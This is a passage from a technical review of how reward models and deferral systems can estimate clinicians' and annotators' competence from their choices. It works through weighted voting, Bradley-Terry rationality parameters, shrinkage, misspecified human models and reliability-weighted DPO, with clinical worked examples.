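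Decisions on other questions can sometimes break this circularity. Suppose one in ten heart failure recommendations concerns the SGLT2 inhibitor. On the other nine, the experienced 30% of clinicians choose correctly 95% of the time and the rest choose correctly 60% of the time. With all clinicians weighted equally, the reward model gets those nine right and the drug wrong. The experienced clinicians agree with it in 85.5% of all cases and their colleagues in 64%, so the system now correctly rates the experienced clinicians as more competent. Fitting beta to these rates gives about 2.0 and 0.7, which is enough for the experienced minority to outvote the rest on the drug in the next round.

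This works only if the majority's shared mistake affects a small part of the field. If the less experienced clinicians avoided every difficult drug, and such drugs made up more than about a quarter of the recommendations, they would agree with the model more often than the experts did, and the system would rate them higher. Estimating competence separately for narrow fields has the same risk, because a field that consists mostly of starting difficult drugs has few other decisions that could reveal the mistake.

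### Checking the reward model against patients' outcomes

The two models could agree with each other and both be wrong, so Singh and colleagues keep patients' outcomes out of the training and use them as a check afterwards. They set aside some cases and test whether the actions the finished reward model prefers are associated with worse outcomes. If so, they reject the model and start again with stronger assumptions about who is competent.

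The check needs many patients. In the earlier figures, 20% of patients enter hospital within a year without the drug and 15% with it. Even if patients received the drug at random, the check would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A practice with 50 clinicians may have enough heart failure patients to check one common drug, but probably not every recommendation. A single check of all the recommendations together could miss a serious mistake in one of them.

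The comparison must also separate the treatment's causal effect from differences in who received it. Suppose the clinicians who start the drug see sicker patients, 27% of whom would have entered hospital without it. The drug lowers this to 20%, the same rate as among the healthier patients who were referred. The check then shows no difference, so a reward model that wrongly scores referral above the drug passes. If the patients on the drug were sicker still, a correct model would fail the check.

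Singh and colleagues therefore consider causal methods essential. Propensity scores estimate how likely each patient was to receive the drug, so that an analyst can compare patients with similar chances. G-methods are for treatments that continue over time, where a laboratory result can be both a consequence of the last dose and a reason for the next. Both methods assume that the record contains everything that affected the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is often doubtful here, because unrecorded facts about patients are one of the five reasons for overriding. Quasi-random assignment of patients to clinicians would make the comparison more credible.

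Records also miss some outcomes. They capture deaths and hospital stays well, but often not a slow decline at home, and they can be incomplete when patients change insurers or go elsewhere for care. Singh and colleagues prefer to work under contracts that pay for results, such as the American government's ACCESS model, which pays according to whether a patient reaches a target, such as a blood pressure level, within a year. This gives the system a clear outcome to check against, although reaching a blood pressure target is not the same as staying healthy.

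A failed check shows that something is wrong but not what. The remedy is to start again with stronger assumptions about competence, which in practice means relying more on credentials and experience. These may be poor guides. The bail judges who beat the algorithm had no more experience than the others, and more than half of the professors' overrides in the eardrum study ended in a wrong diagnosis. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong model will pass by luck. If the chance is 5% on each attempt, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is about 40%, so developers would need fresh cases for the final test.

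### Why variation in competence does not settle the matter

Singh and colleagues state that competence and rewards can be told apart only if competence varies between clinicians. In their invented example, experienced internists override the recommendation for the heart failure drug 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. They take the 15% as a sign that the recommendation is right for about 85% of patients, and attribute the increase from 15% to 80% to lower competence.

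The condition is necessary, because if everyone were equally competent, we could not tell from the overrides whose judgement to prefer. But it isn't sufficient, since the three percentages would be the same if the internists accepted too readily and the newest nurse practitioners were right. Singh and colleagues choose the opposite explanation because they already assume that experience brings competence.

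*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model in which trust in an expert can be positive, zero or negative. With negative trust, the system learns the opposite of what the expert chooses. If the comparisons link all the options, and shared comparisons link the experts, the choices determine the scores except for a constant added to every score, the scale and the sign. Conventions can fix the constant and the scale. The sign matters because reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices the same but makes the worst action look like the best.

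The system therefore needs some other way to choose the sign, and in practice the sign follows the majority of experts. Hosseini and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each of several groups of four experts, with equal trust at the start. The method found the right scores every time when three experts were reliable and one systematically preferred the worse option, but never when only one was reliable and the other three preferred the worse option. In groups of ten, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered the systematically wrong ones and failed when the reliable experts were outnumbered. When the simulations began with large random scores instead of zeros, the success rate with three reliable experts out of four fell to 36%.

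Beta can't be negative in Singh and colleagues' formula, so reversing all the scores changes the predictions. But in their main example, this constraint only makes the majority's view fit better. The 70% who refer all make the same mistake rather than choosing at random, so for this decision they resemble the systematically wrong experts in the simulations, and they outnumber the others.

The need for shared comparisons is also hard to meet in a clinic, where each clinician sees different patients. Hosseini and colleagues gave each simulated expert separate comparisons, and the method still worked when most of the experts were reliable, because a single reward model had to fit everyone's choices. They note that their proof does not cover separate comparisons. Relying on the method would be riskiest if one clinician saw all the patients of a certain kind.

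Some of the variation between clinicians has nothing to do with competence. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for differences in how people use a 0-to-100 rating scale by estimating each rater's habits and shrinking the estimates towards the group's. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, assumes that most differences between its experts are legitimate, because some are stricter than others about which answers they accept. It adds a slope and an offset for each expert to the Bradley-Terry model. The slope works like beta, and the offset can represent a steady lean, which the formula with beta alone leaves out.

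For the heart failure drug, an offset could be written as:

P(start the drug) = σ(β × D + γ)

γ is the clinician's lean towards starting drugs, and it is negative for someone like Clinician B. A negative γ describes him much better than a low β does, but it can only show how he differs from his colleagues. If all the clinicians lean towards referral, the system can explain their choices equally well with negative γs or with lower scores for every drug, because adding 1 to D for every drug and subtracting each clinician's β from their γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The system therefore can't distinguish a lean that everyone shares from good medicine, however much the clinicians differ in other ways.

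### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

By 2026, *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) had already estimated competence and rewards together for systems that learn by watching people. Methods of this kind have had some impressive results, even when most of the people were incompetent. The results seem to depend on whether incompetent people make random mistakes or all make the same one.

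Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, studied software that learns to copy people's actions. They assumed that a person follows the best policy part of the time and otherwise acts at random:

P(action) = ρ × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

ρ is the person's expertise in the current situation, so someone can be an expert in some situations and a novice in others. The software learns everyone's expertise and the best policy together, knowing only who did what.

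In one test, ten simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with obstacles, and nine of them acted almost entirely at random. The method earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary copying. Ordinary copying earned only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were competent, so part of the gain must have come from something other than filtering out bad demonstrators. In another test, three demonstrators were each skilled at a different one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The method combined their strengths and earned 0.70, while the best demonstrator earned 0.44. When all three were good at every task, the method earned 0.89, slightly less than the demonstrators' 0.94.

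One competent demonstrator in ten can be enough if the other nine act randomly, because their actions cancel out. In the heart failure example, the majority's choices all favour referral, so they can outvote even a competent minority of 30%.

Even when mistakes are random, the best policy can't always be recovered. A sharp policy followed by people with low expertise can produce the same actions as a vaguer policy followed by people with high expertise. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can tell these apart under certain conditions. One is that the skills each situation requires are already known. Another is that situations overlap in the skills they require, so the method can't change its estimate of expertise in one situation without affecting its estimates in others. A clinical system would have to learn from its own records which decisions require the same skills.

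They also tried the method on chess endgames played by people, whom they divided into five groups by rating. The estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 in the weakest group to 0.933 in the strongest, though the top two groups barely differed. A learning system that put values this close together into Singh and colleagues' formula would give all five groups nearly the same weight. The method can therefore rank people correctly without producing useful competence weights.

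In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to training language models on people's labels. They tested the method on four sets of texts labelled by people, three of which had annotators of very different quality. On those three, it beat all the alternatives in every comparison, including majority votes and Dawid and Skene's method, and its average lead over the best alternative was 2.9 percentage points. For these tests, they deliberately combined the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers, which suits a method that relies on differences in quality. They included the fourth set, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, as a check because they expected no benefit there.

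They also simulated groups of three annotators, including some with one person who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. Across all the simulations, their method beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons, by about 5 points on average. The gains persisted when annotators made predictable mistakes instead of random ones. But each annotator had a separate pattern of mistakes, which is easier to handle than a majority that has learned the same habit from their employer.

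Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, come closer to Singh and colleagues' formula because they learn a beta for each person who compares pairs of options. Beta runs from −1 for someone who reliably prefers the worse option, through 0 for someone who answers at random, to 1 for an ideal annotator. They alternate between estimating the options' scores and estimating the betas, and a person's beta rises when the options they chose have higher scores than those they rejected. They prove that the fit to the data never gets worse from one round to the next, though this doesn't guarantee that the method finds the best possible fit. They also report that the method stays accurate with many careless or hostile annotators. Their analysis of each round assumes that people and options are paired at random, unlike in a clinic where the hardest cases go to particular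 people.

Earlier methods avoided some of these problems by using trusted answers. Shejole and colleagues describe Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that sets each person's starting competence from questions with known answers. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues that learns rewards and expertise together but uses a trusted set of cases to choose which version of the model to keep. A clinical system could use a panel's verdicts as its trusted answers, as long as the panel didn't share the majority's habits.

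A system may need only a few verified cases to choose between two groups of clinicians who disagree. Suppose one group is right in 80% of the cases where they disagree. If a panel could reliably judge nine of these cases, chosen at random, it would have about a 98% chance of siding with the better group in most of them. Nine cases would reveal very little about any individual clinician, but they could keep the system from starting with the wrong group. The system would need new verified cases for each kind of decision where a different group might be right.

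Developers could also choose who answers which question. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select the comparison and the annotator together, to get as much information as possible from each answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, if two treatments differ by one point, an answer from an expert with a beta of 3 gives about seven times as much information about the difference as an answer from one with a beta of 0.5. A clinic could therefore save disputed cases for its most competent clinicians. But if the system has confused the two groups, this would make the mistake worse by sending the hardest questions to the clinicians who are most consistently wrong.

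## How errors about experts change what is learned

No system will estimate every clinician's competence correctly, so developers need to know which errors change its recommendations and which only slow its learning. Weighted voting is a good first case because there is an exact formula for the best weights.

### The best weight for a vote

Suppose several experts answer the same yes-or-no question, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the experts' errors are independent. An expert with accuracy p says yes with probability p if yes is correct, and with probability 1 − p if no is correct. Her yes therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p / (1 − p), and her no divides them by the same number. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the system should add up the votes, counting yes as positive and no as negative, with this weight for each expert:

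weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A weighted majority vote returns yes if the total is above zero. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known. An expert who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. In the Bradley-Terry model, beta is the same weight for a choice between two actions whose scores differ by one point.

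Suppose three experts have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the system weights each vote by the log-odds of the expert's accuracy. The first expert's weight is 2.20 and the others' are 0.41 each, so she outvotes them both. The system is then right whenever she is, 90% of the time, while a majority vote would be right 79% of the time. A majority vote would need about 40 experts with an accuracy of 0.6 to match her.

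Now suppose that the first expert is also right only 60% of the time, and was lucky when the system tested her.

| Actual accuracies | Following the weights | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 | 90% | 79% |
| 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 | 60% | 65% |

The system now does worse than a simple majority vote because it ignores two opinions that are as good as the one it follows. It also still estimates its accuracy at 90%.

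Such luck is common when a system tests many people briefly. If 50 experts with an accuracy of 0.6 are each tested on 10 cases, the chance that at least one scores 9 or more is about 91%, and the chance that at least one gets all 10 right is 26%. The formula would give an expert with a perfect score infinite weight, so no number of colleagues could outvote her.

### Weights that allow for luck

Capping the weights is one safeguard. If no expert's weight can exceed 0.8 in the example, two colleagues who agree will always outvote the third, so the system takes a majority vote. The cap gains 5 percentage points if the first expert was lucky and loses 11 if she is as good as her record suggests. It therefore helps on average only if the chance that she is that good is below about 31%.

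That chance depends on how common such experts are. Suppose every expert has an accuracy of either 0.9 or 0.6. An expert with an accuracy of 0.9 is almost ten times as likely to score 9 out of 10 as one with an accuracy of 0.6, so following the high scorer beats the majority vote if more than about 4% of experts have an accuracy of 0.9. A cap makes the most sense where experts are known to be similar.

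Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a weight that is always finite, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It suits very small samples, but it would not have solved the problem here. The three weights would be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the lucky expert would still outvote her colleagues. In a large group, it also gives one outstanding expert less influence than log-odds weights do. Five colleagues with an accuracy of 0.6 could outvote someone with an accuracy of 0.99, whereas it would take twelve with log-odds weights.

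A better solution is to shrink an expert's estimated accuracy toward the average before calculating her weight. If experts' true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a score of 9 out of 10 raises her estimate only to about 63%. Her weight is 0.53, and her two colleagues can outvote her. If true accuracies vary more, the same score gives her a larger weight.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that if estimates of experts' accuracies are neither too high nor too low on average, the system will be right as often as the estimates predict. It will do slightly worse than it would with the true accuracies, and the number of experts hardly affects this loss. The raw scores of top-ranked experts are too high on average, but shrinkage corrects this if the assumed spread of accuracies is right.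 Bai and colleagues also find that overestimating an expert usually does more harm than underestimating one.

The shrunken estimate is enough for a single vote. In training, however, the system learns from many responses by the same person, so an error about that person affects all of them. Suppose a clinician's accuracy with a new drug is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, which averages 60%. If she refuses the drug for one patient, the odds against the drug are 1.5 to 1, whether the system uses the average or considers both possibilities. If she refuses it for ten similar patients, a system that uses the average raises 1.5 to the tenth power and gets odds of 58 to 1. A system that considers both possibilities gets 12 to 1, because it allows for the chance that she makes the same mistake repeatedly.

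Including the full uncertainty about competence in training therefore makes the system less confident when its evidence comes from a few people. A developer can do this by drawing many plausible sets of competence values, training a reward model with each, and checking whether the preferred treatment changes. This takes more computing time and accounts only for possibilities the developer has included. If the developer had ruled out an accuracy of 30%, the system would again have been too confident.

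### Which errors change the ranking of actions

Systematic errors in estimating experts' competence are more dangerous than chance errors, such as the one in the lucky expert's weight, because more data will not remove them.

| Error | Effect on the ranking of actions | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Every beta is wrong by the same factor | None | The scores stay on the wrong scale |
| Individual weights are wrong at random | Small with many experts, larger with few | The ranking improves |
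| Weights are wrong for certain types of case | Can reverse it | The wrong ranking remains |
| The system treats a systematic mistake as random noise | Can reverse it | The system becomes surer of the wrong ranking |

If a system assumes that everyone's beta is twice its real value, it will learn score differences half their real size. The best action still has the highest score, but smaller differences are less able to overcome the usual penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour during later training. Suppose a system used to recommend referral four times as often as the drug, and the drug should score 2 points higher. With a penalty of ordinary strength (a factor of 1), training on the correct difference would raise the drug's share of recommendations to 65%. If the learned difference is only 1 point, the drug's share will be 40%, and the system will still recommend referral more often.

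The error in beta may also differ between kinds of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines systems that learn from both comparisons and demonstrations. When people were much more consistent in their comparisons than in their demonstrations, using a standard beta for both made the system underestimate how informative the comparisons were. The correct beta was especially important for deciding what to ask next.

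Random errors in individual weights mostly waste information. If 50 experts are equally good but the system gives half of them three times the weight of the rest, their weighted vote is about as precise as an equal vote among 40. If it gives one expert 50 times the weight of each of the others, the vote is about as precise as an equal vote among four. With enough experts, the ranking is still correct as long as each is right more often than not. Random carelessness doesn't violate that condition. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who considers some questions carefully and answers the rest by flipping a coin. An annotator who is right 90% of the time when careful, but is careful only half the time, is still right 70% of the time overall.

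Errors tied to the type of case are harder to notice, because the weights can be right on average. Suppose an expert is right in 95% of common cases and 30% of rare ones, and one case in ten is rare. Her overall accuracy is 88.5%, which gives her a weight of 2.04. Two colleagues who are right 70% of the time on every type of case have a combined weight of 1.69, so she always outvotes them. In rare cases, the system will be right 30% of the time, while a majority vote would be right 62% of the time.

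The system can reverse the ranking even if every expert usually picks the better action. Suppose drug A is 2 points better than referral and drug B is 1 point better. One clinician makes all the choices between A and referral, and another makes all those between B and referral. Both have a beta of 1, but the system uses a beta of 3 for the first. She chooses A 88% of the time, from which the system infers that A is only 0.67 points better than referral. It infers the correct 1 point for B, so it ranks B above A, and more choices of the same kind would not correct this. Having the clinicians share some cases would reveal the error by showing that they are equally consistent.

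Weighting experts separately for each type of case would also help. Where there are too few cases to do this, the weights should move back towards equality rather than towards the expert's overall score. But separate weights don't protect against mistakes that the highest-rated experts share. Competence weights give these mistakes more influence than equal weights would, which Singh and colleagues call amplification bias. They recommend comparing the reward model with guidelines, other sites and patients' outcomes.

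Treating a systematic mistake as random noise is worse still, because any positive weight on the expert's choices pushes the system in the wrong direction. Suppose Clinician B refers every heart failure patient, and the system gives his choices a low weight, with a beta of 0.1. If the system assumes that one of the two actions is better by one point, each referral multiplies the odds in favour of referral by about 1.105. After 100 referrals, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. The low weight only delays the wrong conclusion, so the system has to represent the mistake itself.

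One way to avoid learning the wrong thing from an expert's decisions is to correct the system's assumptions about which options he had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of someone who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes they considered both will learn that they like flashy packaging. Similarly, if Clinician B cannot safely start the drug, he is not choosing between the drug and referral, and a system that accounts for this will learn nothing about the drug from his referrals. In the study, some wrong assumptions about the available options did little harm, but in the most extreme case the robot's estimate moved strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

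### Experiments with wrong models of people

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm done by people's irrational behaviour with the harm done by misunderstanding it. Simulated people with various biases acted in random decision problems and in a car environment, and a robot inferred their rewards. When the robot knew the type of bias, the biases made only a modest difference to how well it did. When it treated every bias as random noise, it did much worse.

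A person in a grid who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. A robot that learns from this choice, and assumes the person makes only occasional random errors, concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. Similarly, a clinician who thinks only about a drug's side effects in the first month could mislead a system about the drug's benefits over a year.

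Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how accurate a model of a person must be for a system to learn from them. For tasks with continuous actions, they prove that a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still lead the system to infer a badly wrong reward. But the example in their proof is contrived, because the person departs from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the data.

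Under a further condition, they prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is the average difference between the predicted and actual probabilities of the person's actions, measured by KL divergence. The constant c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error.

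One test used three small grids where a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or risk a longer route to a larger one. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others undervalued later rewards. In both groups, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad.

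The researchers then collected games from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and gradually changed the assumed model from near-perfect play to this imitation. As the model became more realistic, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate.

This is good evidence that a rough model of people can be useful, but the proof's conditions are stricter than a clinical system could meet. As stated, the proof requires every choice to be informative about every part of the reward. A score that matters only for a rare type of patient breaks this condition, because choices about other patients provide no information about it. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single best reward. That excludes the practice where 70% of clinicians refer and 30% start the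 drug, since two opposite reward models could each explain the overrides.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) created four simulated teachers, each reliable about a different range of behaviour. The teachers compared pairs of short recordings of a simulated machine. The machine learned from their answers either to balance a pole on a cart or to walk. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

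| How the system chose a teacher | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most reliable teacher for each question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is far too large to be luck. In balancing, the results varied so much that five runs leave doubt about whether there was an improvement. The system also balanced better when it avoided comparing recordings from different teachers' areas, because no teacher judged such pairs reliably, but only if it also avoided uninformative pairs.

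The researchers gave the system each teacher's true beta for every question, so the experiment shows how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) also assumes the betas are known in advance. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) instead estimates them, then weighs how much a teacher's answer would reveal against the cost of asking.

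### Weighting the people who train language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers were testing estimated weights on real annotators' choices between answers from language models. Most of these tests use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Standard DPO treats every recorded choice as correct.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how likely each choice is to be correct from the annotator's reliability, r, and the probability, m, that the model itself gives to that choice:

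P(choice is correct) = r × m / [r × m + (1 − r) × (1 − m)]

Suppose the model gives an annotator's choice a 20% probability of being correct. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the choice has a 69% chance of being correct, and training still mostly follows it. If the reliability is 0.6, the chance is 27%, and training mostly follows the opposite choice. Training then moves the annotator's reliability towards the average of these probabilities over all their choices.

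The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with those of a reference model, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The trained models' win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral.

Much of the benefit seems to come from correcting individual choices rather than from knowing who the better annotators are. On another dataset, which did not identify annotators, Cao and colleagues treated all the choices as coming from one person. The method could not give some annotators more weight than others, yet Mistral's result still rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, the largest gain with DPO.

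The size of that gain also depended on the reliability assumed at the start. It was 7 points with a starting value of 0.9, but only 2.4 to 2.9 points with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. Results without the length correction varied less. Cao and colleagues prove that the method finds annotators' true reliability if the model's probabilities are already right, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong choices.

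Huang, Zong and colleagues compared estimated weights with equal votes in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). They applied Dawid and Skene's method to the annotators' choices, then gave more influence to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. The next table shows the results of these steps separately for Llama 3, trained with DPO on MultiPref. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against a reference model. Arena-Hard is a set of more difficult questions.

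| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, without the least confident choices | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| More influence for agreement, without reliability estimates | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Reliability estimates only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Reliability estimates and more influence for agreement | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

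Reliability estimates provided most of the improvement. Without them, giving more influence to agreement made two of the three results worse than equal votes. But the estimates also increased the share of comparisons classified as ties from 12% to 29%, and the system dropped ties. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing close calls, since dropping the least confident choices achieved about half the gain on Arena-Hard.

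The full method beat equal votes in 32 of 36 comparisons across two datasets, two language models and three training techniques, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 involved SimPO, a variant of DPO that had done very badly with equal votes on one dataset. On that dataset, the method improved all six SimPO results, but five were still worse than the model's results before SimPO training.

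Huang and colleagues found that annotators with extremely low reliability scores had mostly labelled very few examples, so these scores may be poor measures of their competence. Shrinkage would have reduced this problem. The second dataset didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used the position of each answer in the record as a stand-in for a person. The method still helped, which makes it harder to interpret the scores as measures of anyone's expertise.

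Another approach weights each choice rather than the person who made it. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) start with full trust in every choice. They reduce the weight of a choice that strongly contradicts the model, and reverse the choice if the evidence is strong enough. When they deliberately reversed between 10% and 30% of the labels in a dataset, the results did not get worse as the share of reversed labels grew, and they were better than those of standard DPO trained on the original labels.

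Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what one choice can reveal. Suppose we know how much better one answer is, and a recorded choice is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. The best possible test will be wrong with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

In the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate is 27% for a score difference of 1 and about 5% for a difference of 3. Most overrides are one clinician's decision about one patient, so a system often can't distinguish a mistake from a reasonable decision in a close case.

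The guarantee that the method finds the right ranking also requires the first version of the model to be roughly right. If most clinicians make the same mistake, the first version may learn it, and the method could then reverse the choices of the clinicians who were right.

### Equal weights as the baseline to beat

Equal weights require no estimates, and they lose little when experts are similar. Competence weights should therefore be used only if they outperform equal weights on cases that were not used to estimate them. The comparison should also cover each important type of case separately, because an expert who is usually right can still make the system much worse on rare cases.

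A hospital can make this comparison with fairly few verified cases, because it needs only the cases where the two methods disagree. In the example of the three experts, the weights and the majority vote disagree when both colleagues contradict the first expert. If her accuracy is 0.9, this happens in 18% of cases, and she is right in 80% of them. If her accuracy is 0.6, it happens in 24% of cases, and she is right in 40% of them. Among 20 such disagreements, she would be right about 16 times if her record reflects her true accuracy and about 8 times if it was luck. To collect 20 disagreements, the hospital would need roughly 80 to 110 cases with independent opinions from all three experts, but it would need to find the correct answer for only those 20.

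## When competence estimates steer later decisions

If a hospital's competence estimates outperform equal weights, it will probably want to use them for more than training. The system could send difficult cases to the experts with the highest estimates, or ask for a second opinion when someone with a low estimate overrides its recommendation. Singh and colleagues also want the system to use the estimates to change how it presents a recommendation. Clinician B would see the advice to start the heart failure drug together with the patient's kidney function and potassium, a note that both are in range, and a dosing schedule. His supervisor would see a summary of where he needs support. All these uses affect which cases and responses the system records next, so a wrong estimate can generate data that seem to confirm it.

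### Sending a case to whoever is more likely to be right

In learning to defer, a model answers some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions on samples of the expert's decisions. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether the classifier or the expert should give it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, state the best possible rule for a group of experts:

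defer if: accuracy of the best expert on this case ≥ probability that the model's top answer is right

If consulting an expert has a cost, the expert's accuracy must exceed the model's by at least that cost.

The rule needs the expert's accuracy on the case at hand, but a system may have only the expert's overall accuracy. The table shows 1,000 cases and an expert whose overall accuracy is 85%.

| | Common cases | Rare cases |
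|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 800 | 200 |
| Model's accuracy | 92% | 75% |
| Expert's estimated accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Expert's true accuracy | 90% | 65% |
| Who decides | Model | Expert |
| Errors if the model decides | 64 | 50 |
| Errors under the deferral rule | 64 | 70 |

The estimate of 85% is correct on average, but the rule sends the expert only the cases he handles badly. The system predicts that total errors will fall from 114 to 94, but they rise to 134.

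If later tests reveal the correct answers, the expert's measured accuracy will drop to 65% because he now sees only rare cases, even though his skill hasn't changed. If the system instead treats his answers as correct, it won't detect his errors, and 35% of the new labels it trains on will be wrong.

### Several experts, and experts without a record

Adding an expert can make a system worse in practice. A larger group is more likely to include someone who was lucky in a short test, and the model may then defer to an expert less accurate than itself. In theory, the best possible system can't get worse, since it can ignore the added expert.

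Liu and colleagues found another problem, which arises during training. The usual method treats every expert as an extra possible answer and divides the probability among all the answers. Suppose the correct diagnosis should have a probability of 80% and the runner-up 20%. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the training targets become 44% and 11%. With ten such experts, they become 9% and 2%, which makes the two diagnoses much harder for the model to tell apart. In a test on photographs, the whole system's accuracy fell when the researchers added simulated experts who each knew different breeds of dog.

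For each training case, their remedy counts only one expert, the one the model has most confidence in among those who answered correctly. They report better results with both simulated and real experts. But the method uses the correct answer and every expert's answer for each training case, whereas an override log usually has one clinician's response and no verified answer.

A new colleague has no record at all. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, build a profile from a few cases with known answers. If an expert was right in t of n cases of a given diagnosis, the estimated accuracy is:

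(1 + t) / (2 + n)

An expert who got nine of ten cases right has an estimated accuracy of 83%, with an uncertainty of about 10 points, and an expert with no past cases has an estimate of 50%. A developer can also include what is already known about the expert, such as a specialty. The rejector compares the model's confidence with this estimate and its uncertainty, without using the expert's identity. On four sets of medical images, when the experts were unlike those in the training data, the method performed up to 28% better in relative terms than earlier methods. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* has a similar design, and its tests included real human annotators.

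Other methods also aim to use few labels. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a handful of an expert's past decisions to predict whether that expert would be right on each remaining image, then trains on the predictions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) sends ambiguous cases to the expert who seems most suitable based on a small test set for each expert, without training a deferral rule. It reduced expert labels by up to 91.3% but leaves experts whose performance changes over time to future work.

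Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, allow experts to come and go while the system learns. They prove that the system's total shortfall grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. Under that guarantee, going from a thousand cases to a million reduces the average shortfall per case only tenfold, or about thirtyfold if the data are less noisy. Few clinics will ever have a million cases of one kind, so the guarantee gives them little protection against a bad early estimate.

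### Mistakes that stop the evidence from arriving

*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) studies an assistant that checks a junior clinician's diagnoses. It can accept the diagnosis, replace it with its own, or ask a senior doctor. Asking carries a higher penalty than replacing the diagnosis, but it is the only choice that reveals the correct answer.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, stepping in 0.05 and asking 0.4. A junior clinician thinks a patient is healthy, but the assistant assigns a probability of 20% to healthy and 70% to early dementia. The expected loss is 0.80 for accepting the clinician's judgement, 0.35 for stepping in and 0.40 for asking, so an assistant that considers only the present case will step in. If the true probability of dementia is 50%, the expected loss from stepping in is 0.55, and the assistant should have asked. Because it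 didn't ask, it learns nothing and will do the same with the next similar patient.

Jarrett and colleagues therefore place extra value on asking the senior doctor when the answer should improve later decisions. Their method did better than the alternatives on several datasets, but it assumes that the senior doctor is always right, and the professors in the eardrum study were sometimes wrong.

Singh and colleagues describe the same problem for recommendations. Once a system stops showing a recommendation, nobody can accept it, so the system can't gather evidence in its favour. Suppose a system drops any recommendation that fewer than four of the first ten clinicians accept. A good recommendation that clinicians accept 60% of the time has about a 5.5% chance of failing this test, so the system would drop about 11 out of 200 such recommendations by chance. A bad recommendation that passes by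 chance stays on the screen and collects overrides, so the system can correct that kind of mistake much more easily.

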